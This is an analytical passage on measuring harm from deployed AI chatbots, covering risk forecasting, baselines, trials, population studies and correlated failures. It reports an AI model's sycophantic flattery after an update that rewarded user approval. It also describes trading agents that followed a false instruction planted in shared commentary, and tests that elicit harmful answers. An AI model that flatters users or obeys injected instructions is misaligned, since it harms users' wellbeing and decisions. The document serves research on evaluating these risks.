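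More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is quite loose for counting severe cases, since a "severe" from Opus and a "moderate" from a person count as agreement. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture and should not be read as precise estimates. They add that the rates may not apply to other companies' chatbots, and that they studied each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow users across conversations.

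They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially around June 2025, but people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and the mix of raters may have changed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a higher share of thumbs up than average, so a company that relied on complaints to count this sort of harm could miss much of it.

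### Forecasting failures that a test has not found

All of these counts need a deployment that is already running. A developer deciding whether to release a model has only test results, and a small test will usually miss a rare failure. Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate the risk posed by queries the tester hasn't seen.

Two queries may both draw refusals in a test, yet one may have a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and the other one in a billion. The method uses such differences and has four steps:

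1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
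4. Extend the line to the share that matters at deployment, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues found that their scores often followed this pattern.

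Here is a hypothetical example with 1,000 test queries:

| Riskiest query in every | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured chances are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this trend continues, the next two tenfold increases give $10^{-2.67}$ and $10^{-1.78}$. If 100,000 users each sent one query and received one answer, the same trend implies about a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer. Slightly more than half of that risk would come from the ten riskiest queries, none of which is likely to have been in the test.

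Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another AI wrote up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The misses could be large, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

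The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

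The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They also assumed that deployment queries would resemble test queries, but attackers adapt and users find new uses for a chatbot. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so a few unusual queries could tilt it.

A straight line also can't reveal a separate kind of failure that never appeared in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of this. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases belongs to a rare type, the chance that $m$ test cases include none of it but $N$ deployment cases include at least one is

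$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right].$$

If one case in 100,000 is of the rare type, there is about a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 cases will include no rare cases and a deployment of a million will include at least one. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary cases, and a line fitted to them could look perfectly straight.

### Asking the same question many times

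Safety tests usually cover many questions but sample only a few answers to each. If a question draws a dangerous answer 1% of the time, three attempts will miss the danger 97% of the time. A hundred attempts will miss it 37% of the time, and three hundred about 5%.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared two kinds of test on about 90 prompts covering 18 categories of risk. The usual test took three answers per prompt at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model almost always choose its most likely next word. The three answers are therefore often nearly identical, and the second and third add little information. The deeper test took more answers, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the first test could have substantially different failure rates on the second.

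Broadwater counted any answer that the grader did not label safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish, so the failure rate is not a rate of harm. The calculation also treats answers as independent, but Broadwater acknowledges that server conditions could make them fail together, which would make the reported ranges too narrow. Calculating a total across deployments from the failure rate on 90 test prompts would also require an estimate of how often users ask similar questions.

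When failures are very rare, repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples to find them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces that number by creating an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. Suppose a harmful answer has a one in a million chance under the real model and a one in ten chance under the unsafe version. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about a hundred harmful answers. Weighting each one by 1/100,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, gives an estimate of one in a million for the real model. Getting a hundred harmful answers from the real model would take about a hundred million samples.

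This works well only if the unsafe version can produce the harmful answers that the real one would. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using a second model. They start many answers from the original and periodically shift sampling towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to become harmful, judging by the model's internal activity. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling.

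### Why outsiders can rarely check the count

An outside researcher can repeat a test on a public model but usually can't repeat a count of real conversations, because they are private and the company may soon delete them. The company also chooses the definitions, classifier and sample. Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic deletes ordinary ones sooner. They published their classification prompts, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own data. But outsiders still can't check Opus's classifications against the original conversations, and Anthropic both held those conversations and made Opus.

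Published usage data may also leave out whole deployments. The figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) are aggregated and cover only individual plans, so they don't measure exposure through businesses that build on OpenAI's models. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, even its developer may not know how many conversations they have with it.

Researchers without company data often depend on volunteers. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes two studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The studies drew partly on chats that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals involving chatbots. Such records can show how a conversation went wrong in far more detail than a company's percentages, but researchers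 can't tell from them how often this happens, because people with bad experiences chose to submit them and nobody knows how many users they represent.

Researchers can also pose as users. On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit, reported that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the test used more than a dozen accounts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by releasing the activation times, but so few test accounts would still not show how many real teenagers were affected.

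Regulators, unlike researchers, can demand that companies disclose how they measure harm. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers, as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* reports. To check a figure such as OpenAI's 0.07%, an auditor would need the definitions, the number of users sampled, the classifier's error rates and any correction the company applied. Independent clinicians would also have to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. They could do this on the company's systems so that private conversations stay there.

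## Separating harm the system caused from harm that would have happened anyway

Even a careful count of people who came to harm while using an AI system includes some who would have come to harm without it. *Excess harm* is the harm observed minus the harm that would have occurred under a stated alternative, which researchers call the baseline or counterfactual. Its size depends on which alternative the investigator chooses.

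### Four baselines

Suppose a million people consult a chatbot about chest pain in a year, and 1,000 of them suffer lasting damage because they get treatment too late. Suppose also that an investigator somehow knows how many of the same million would have suffered such damage in four other situations.

| Alternative | Harmed under the alternative | Excess harm | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
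| No AI, so people decide for themselves | 1,300 | −300 | Is the public better off with the service? |
| A nurse on a telephone line | 600 | 400 | Should a health service replace its nurses with the chatbot? |
| Another company's model | 800 | 200 | Could the deployer have chosen a safer model? |
| The previous version of the same model | 950 | 50 | Should the developer have released the update? |

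All four figures are correct, so the developer could truthfully advertise that its chatbot spares 300 people a year, and a critic could truthfully reply that it harms 400. They disagree about which alternative was available. If nobody would have paid for the nurses, the 400 is a poor measure of the chatbot's effect, though it may be a good argument for hiring nurses.

The "no AI" baseline also needs to specify how many people lose access. One person who loses access to a chatbot might search the web instead. If nobody had a chatbot, far more people would call their doctors, and the health service might have to hire staff to answer them. An experiment that takes the chatbot away from a few people estimates the effect of individuals losing access, but could be badly wrong about the effect of everyone losing it.

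Each excess is also a net figure. The 400 in the second row could be 400 people whom a nurse would have sent to hospital in time, or 700 such people minus 300 others whom the nurse would have wrongly reassured.

### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists have standard measures for this problem. The *relative risk*, RR, is the risk of an outcome among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who are not exposed. If the exposure causes the whole difference, the share of cases among exposed people that is excess is the *attributable fraction among the exposed*:

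$$\frac{RR-1}{RR}.$$

The share of all cases in the population that is excess also depends on $p$, the proportion of people exposed. It is the *population attributable fraction*:

$$\frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of adults use a chatbot, users have 1.2 times non-users' risk of depression, and there are 10,000 cases in the population. The population attributable fraction is 0.06/1.06, or 5.7%, which is about 566 cases.

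| | Cases | Excess cases |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3,396 | 566 |
| Non-users | 6,604 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 566 |

Among users, one in six cases of depression (16.7%) is excess. The rest would have occurred anyway, and these figures don't show which cases are which. An investigator could be confident that the chatbot caused hundreds of cases and still be unable to name one person whose depression it caused, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to sue.

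The probability that the chatbot played a part in a given user's illness may be higher than one in six. If the chatbot prevented 200 cases and caused 766, the excess would still be 566. It might also bring forward a depression that would have started a year later. Over a long enough period, that person would not count as an excess case, despite having lost a year of good health.

The formulas require a causal relative risk, but surveys usually provide only an association between chatbot use and harm. If lonely people are more likely to start using a chatbot, users will have more depression than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect. The formulas also assume that the chatbot has no effect on non-users.

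### Harm that reaches people who never used the system

Randomisation deals with the first problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, lonely people are about equally likely to land in either group, and a later difference between large groups is probably due to the chatbot. The second problem remains, because one person's use can affect someone else.

Suppose one partner in each of a million couples uses a chatbot, and an update makes it flatter users so much that their risk of depression rises by one percentage point. The other partners' risk rises by the same amount, because they have to live with someone who now expects to be right all the time. The update causes 20,000 extra cases. A trial that randomises users and follows only users would find the one-point increase but give an estimate of only 10,000, because it misses the cases among partners.

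The trial can underestimate the harm even if it includes everybody. Suppose now that both partners use the chatbot, and a researcher gives the update to a random half of all users. Those who get it have one extra point of risk from their own chatbot and, on average, half a point from their partner's. Those who don't get it still have the half point from their partner's. The difference between the groups is one point, but releasing the update to everyone would add two points to each user's risk.

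A *group-level trial* randomises whole towns, schools or workplaces and compares everyone in them, including non-users. In the example, risk would be two points higher in towns with the update than in towns without it. A researcher can also separate the update's direct effect from spillover by giving the update to all users in some towns, half the users in others and nobody in the rest. In the half-treated towns, users without the update would have a risk half a point higher than users in the untreated towns, and only spillover could explain the difference.

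Group-level trials need far more people, because residents of one town resemble each other. The standard adjustment divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of a group. With 40 towns, 1,000 people in each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 40,000 participants provide about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. Comparing towns would still not measure spillovers that cross town boundaries, such as a change in national politics.

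In a *staggered release*, the developer sends an update to different regions in random order, and the regions still waiting serve as controls for those that have it. The comparison includes people who don't use the system, but it ends when the last region gets the update, so it can only measure harms that appear before then.

When an update reaches everyone at once, investigators have to compare the population with its own past. In an *interrupted time series*, they project the earlier trend forward and measure how far the outcome departs from it when the update arrives. The method detects sudden effects well, but it can't detect harm that the old and new versions have in common, and slow effects are hard to distinguish from the trend.

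*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The researchers listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or altered a companion. They tracked the language of posts in Reddit forums about the platforms and used other forums to control for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. Several outcomes, including suicidal expression and loneliness, increased more when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

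Do and colleagues probably overestimate the average effect because, except where users lost their companion altogether, they included a change only if it had a documented negative reaction. This left out updates that upset nobody. The mix of people posting on the forum may also have changed overnight, as people who don't normally post came to complain. Still, the study is a useful warning about baselines. Taking a companion away can cause distress even if people would have been better off never having had it, so we can't infer the benefit of introducing a system from the harm of removing it.

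### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to all of ChatGPT within two days and reversed it by the following Tuesday. OpenAI's account omits most of the information needed to estimate the update's causal effects, although a change that reaches every instance and is then reversed might look like an ideal natural experiment.

Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

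- It scored the model on sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talked to it informally, which the company calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI recorded their thumbs up and down, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it.

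The scores and the A/B test looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and OpenAI went ahead because of the A/B test results. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

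The A/B test had a control group, which most studies of chatbots and mental health lack, but it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

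In a randomised comparison from the same work, people who used a sycophantic chatbot later rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one, a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seemed to account for much of the difference in satisfaction. A company that measured only which chatbot people preferred would have picked the one that left them slightly less satisfied with other people.

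Even with a better outcome measure, a small test would not have been enough to detect the harm. Suppose a mental health crisis normally affects one ChatGPT user in 10,000 each week, and the update raised that risk by 20%. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, the update would cause 10,000 extra crises in a week. A trial would need about 4.3 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

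To estimate what the update did, investigators would need at least:

- the times at which each account received the update, the Sunday-night change to its instructions and the old model;
- a record of how OpenAI chose who received the update first, because early and late accounts are comparable only if the order was close to random;
- outcomes from outside the chat, such as surveys or medical records, for the same people before and after;
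- outcomes for partners and relatives, including those who never used ChatGPT;
- several months of follow-up.

OpenAI published the dates of the rollout and reversal but no data on outcomes. Even with full records, the rollout would provide at most two days in which some users had the update and others didn't. An argument might show up in that window, but a divorce that followed it would come months later, after everyone had been exposed to the update. The A/B test might be more useful if OpenAI chose the testers at random and can still follow up both groups. It would only compare the update with the previous version, so it couldn't show whether people were better or worse off for using ChatGPT at all.

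OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers may spot problems that a test misses, but they would be a poor group for estimating harm because people who sign up to test chatbots are unlikely to resemble the users most at risk.

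### What randomised trials have found

The largest trial with OpenAI's involvement ran for four weeks and appeared a month before the sycophantic update. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

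The effects were small. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people using the neutral or expressive voice were slightly less lonely than people using text, with regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants' starting loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. Voice users were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

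The adjustment for time is a weakness. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given text, so the voice probably increased use. If longer use does harm, adjusting for time removes part of the effect the trial set out to measure.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This finding has the most obvious bearing on public health, but Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign how much time people spent. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised less over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year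 could explain either change, as the researchers acknowledge.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, by altering its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

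The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which excludes all but a very small average effect over a month. Social health did not differ clearly either.

Kirk and colleagues checked whether averages were hiding a minority of users who did badly. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month these people came to like the chatbot less but feel sadder when conversations ended. Warm versions produced about one more such person for every 23 users than cold versions did. That implies rates of roughly 25% for warm versions and 21% for cold ones, a relative risk of about 1.2. About five in six of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would therefore be expected to show it with a cold one too. The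 evidence is modest (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test), and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

Whether one result from the trial shows harm depends on the baseline. People assigned to discuss their emotions with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once. The emotional group had done no worse than these people, and the political group had done better. On this comparison, discussing emotions did no harm, and those participants only missed the benefit of discussing politics. However, the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies, so this evidence is only suggestive.

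All of these trials compare one chatbot with another, or one way of using a chatbot with another. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that relatively little research compares using a chatbot with abstaining. Even control groups don't always abstain. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigns one group a task without AI because an earlier trial told its control group to use AI and the internet as normal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships relative to controls.

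### Population evidence from 2026

Trials of a few weeks with paid volunteers can't show how years of ordinary use affect a population. Two American studies by the same team came closer to doing so in 2026, but their findings suggest different conclusions.

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI daily. After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. Odds ratios exaggerate relative risk when an outcome is common. About a quarter of the sample had at least moderate depression, so the relative risk is nearer 1.2. If daily use caused the entire difference, it would account for about 2% of cases (the population attributable fraction).

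AI use may have caused none of the depression. Everyone answered the survey only once, so we can't tell which came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well. Only personal use was significantly associated with depression, not use for work or school. This could be because personal conversations with AI are harmful, or because unhappy people seek someone to talk to.

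The second study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), followed people over time, using surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers using this method write down the trial they would have liked to run, then apply statistical weights so that the groups who chose each option are as similar as possible at the start. People who used AI at least several times a week later scored 0.18 points lower on a depression scale from 0 to 27 than people who used it less. The 95% range ran from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so the study found no effect in either direction.

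This is evidence that not all of the other survey's association is causal, because daily users there scored about one point higher than people who never used AI, which is outside the range. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined heavy use differently. Also, only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and if people who became depressed were less likely to return, the study would have missed them.

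Finding no average effect also doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose one frequent user in twenty got worse by ten points, enough to go from no symptoms to moderate depression, and nobody else changed. The average would rise by half a point, which is still within the range. Perlis and colleagues looked for subgroups with different effects and found none, but a sample this small would contain few such people. They conclude that AI use is unlikely to increase depression in most adults and that harm to vulnerable people remains possible.

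Research suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. PsyPost, apparently writing about the same study, reports a different result for a broader measure of social connection. Less connected people later used chatbots more, but greater use did not lead to less connection. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

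People who form close attachments to chatbots may fare worse than the average user. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who started using AI companions with similar users who didn't, and compared how each group's posts changed over time. Expressions of depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more among the companion users. Matching on past posts can't rule out that something went wrong in people's lives just before they sought a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with humans. However, all its participants used Character.AI, a companion service, and only 439 of 1,182 completed the second survey a year later.

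Very rare and severe outcomes need another kind of data, because a survey of 20,000 people might include no cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched one American medical centre's records from December 2022 to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 28 whose psychosis had apparently become worse through using a chatbot. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. If they are right, most of the excess harm was more severe or longer illness, which a count of extra cases would miss.

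Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which is weak evidence that GPT-4o caused harm. About 16 would have come after the release if the cases had been spread evenly over the study period. Far more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about "AI psychosis" and may have asked about it more often. Only 15 of the 28 records name ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation and call for studies that include the chat logs. If those logs recorded the model version for each reply, researchers could at least check which patients had used GPT-4o and whether any had used it in the last week of April 2025.

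## Measuring how far copies fail together

A health service or an insurer would find a thousand excess cases a year much harder to handle if nearly all of them arrived in one week than if about three arrived each day. An investigator therefore needs to know how far instances fail on the same occasions, as well as how often they fail.

The usual measure is the correlation between the failures of two instances, $r$. It is 0 if a failure by one makes a failure by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. If $n$ instances each fail with probability $p$, and every pair has correlation $r$, the total number of failures has

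$$\text{mean} = np, \qquad \text{variance} = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

The mean doesn't depend on $r$, because correlation changes when failures happen and not how likely each one is. The variance does depend on it, and with many instances the effect is enormous. Here are the figures for a million instances that each have a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day:

| | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.01$ |
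|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 32 | about 3,160 |
| Effective number of independent instances | 1,000,000 | about 100 |

With no correlation, nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the daily count is three times the mean. For example, there could be no failures on ten days out of eleven and 11,000 on the other. An inspector who picked a day at random would then have a 91% chance of seeing no failures.

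The last row of the table uses the sample-size adjustment for group-level trials, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, to give the number of independent instances whose average failure rate would vary as much as the real one. This number approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows, so ten million instances with the same correlation would still count as only about 100. It describes only how much the failure rate varies, and the million instances still cause an average of a thousand failures a day.

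An investigator with good logs can estimate $r$ from the variance of the daily totals. After allowing for changes in traffic and in the mix of users, which also make totals vary, the investigator divides the variance by $np(1-p)$, which gives $1+(n-1)r$. If the standard deviation were 100 instead of 32, the variance would be ten times as large and $r$ would be about 0.000009. A correlation that small triples the standard deviation, but no comparison of individual pairs could detect it. If the bad days come once every few years, a few months of logs will probably contain none.

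When two users ask different questions, each instance generates its answer separately, so sharing weights does not in itself make the instances fail at the same time. They are more likely to fail on the same day only if something affects both, such as a bad update or a false news story that both retrieve.

When two copies answer the same question, the correlation between their errors depends on how the risk of error varies across questions. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong. If every question carries the same 10% risk, two copies' errors on a question are independent, and asking a second copy is a useful check. If the model always fails on one question in ten and never on the others, the correlation is 1 and the second copy adds nothing. Most published correlations compare answers to the same questions, so using them in the formula for a million users having separate conversations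 would be a mistake.

### Trading agents that make the same mistake

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies this arithmetic to AI trading agents. It divides each agent's order into a part that corrects the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder, which might come from a habit of following trends or from running short of cash. If the remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average across $N$ agents is

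$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not, so it sets a floor under the risk.

To measure the floor, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and averaged five answers to each. They then removed the corrective part and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and would not fall below the floor of 0.010 however many models were combined. An unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones. The finding that capability matters more than having the same developer also rests on these 21 pairs, which are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be because each model appears in six of them.

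The researchers also simulated markets, each with agents running one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model) and "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. When the agents had accurate information, acting alike helped because they were mostly right, and the price tracked the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. Gemini did best because it placed larger orders when the price was wrong. When it made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3, compared with 2.1 for Sonnet.

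The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same commentary, with the false claim in every round that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% under neutral commentary to between 42% and 68% under the false commentary, depending on the model.

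The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether agents followed instructions. Each condition had only three runs.

The floor of 0.010 comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't measure how far copies fail together. The markets did contain copies, but none mixed several AI models, so the results don't show whether a mixed population would have done better. A mixed population that read the same commentary might have made the same mistake. The researchers also varied the agents' share of the market but not their number, so they have yet to test the prediction that the floor persists in a larger population.

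Their framework does suggest how much mixing model families could help. It splits the remainder into a part common to one model family, a part common to all agents and a part specific to each agent. Suppose these make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the variance. Two agents from one family then have a correlation of 0.6, and two from different families 0.2. A large population from one family would be worth at most 1.7 independent agents, compared with nearly 5 if every agent came from a different family. Mixing can't remove the part common to all agents. In the simulations, this came mainly from their identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or reach their stock limits at similar times.

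### When every system fails the same person

Failures can also coincide on particular people. *Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of one possible result, which they call *outcome homogenization*:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}.$$

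For the three employers who each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten, $H$ is 1 if their programs err independently and 100 if the programs always make the same decision.

$H$ can exceed 1 even when the systems have nothing in common, because some people are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the applicants have ordinary CVs that no program gets wrong, and half have unusual ones that each program wrongly rejects 20% of the time. Each program then wrongly rejects 10% of applicants overall. Even if the programs err independently on each CV, four applicants in a thousand would be wrongly rejected by all three employers, and $H$ would be 4. An investigator therefore needs to compare the systems with others that differ only in what they share.

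Bommasani and colleagues compared groups of systems trained on the same sample with groups trained on separate samples from the same population, using German loan records, US census records and a third dataset. Training on the same sample usually raised $H$. The two kinds of group had nearly identical error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have told them apart. In the census data, $H$ was close to 1 when measured for racial groups but higher when measured for individuals. An audit that compared only racial groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

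Sharing a *foundation model*, a broadly trained model that others adapt to their own tasks, had less consistent effects. In one experiment, systems had to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, systems trained from scratch on the photographs were more homogeneous than those built on the foundation model CLIP. The researchers suggest that the systems trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of the same photo collection, and that CLIP's much broader training made this less likely.

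In the language experiments, systems that kept all the foundation model's weights and added a simple classifier were the most homogeneous. Systems that changed less than 0.1% of the weights were about as homogeneous as systems that retrained all of them. The share of weights that systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail the same people. The experiments also adapted one model to different tasks, but many deployments run a model unchanged, and several employers may use it for the same task.

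The main study of commercial systems is *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023). They examined systems that classify text, images and speech, and found that some users were misclassified by every available system. When a company improved its system, the change mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

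### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also hurt the organisations that adopt it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The paper proves that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

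Suppose there are three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 2 and Carl is worth nothing. A correct ranking puts them in that order, and a wrong one reverses it. Private rankings are wrong 30% of the time, independently of each other, and the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is:

| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
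|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

In each column, a firm gets more by using the algorithm. But when both firms use it, each gets 5.00, less than the 5.13 each would get if both used private rankings. This is because they both miss Ana whenever the algorithm is wrong, which is 20% of the time. With private rankings, they both miss her only when both rankings are wrong, which is 9% of the time.

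The result depends on the numbers. If the algorithm were wrong less than about 17% of the time, both firms would be better off using it. If Ben were worth 8 instead of 2, missing Ana would matter much less and the advantage of independent rankings would disappear. The theorem therefore requires that when two rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking.

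### Do shared algorithms shut people out?

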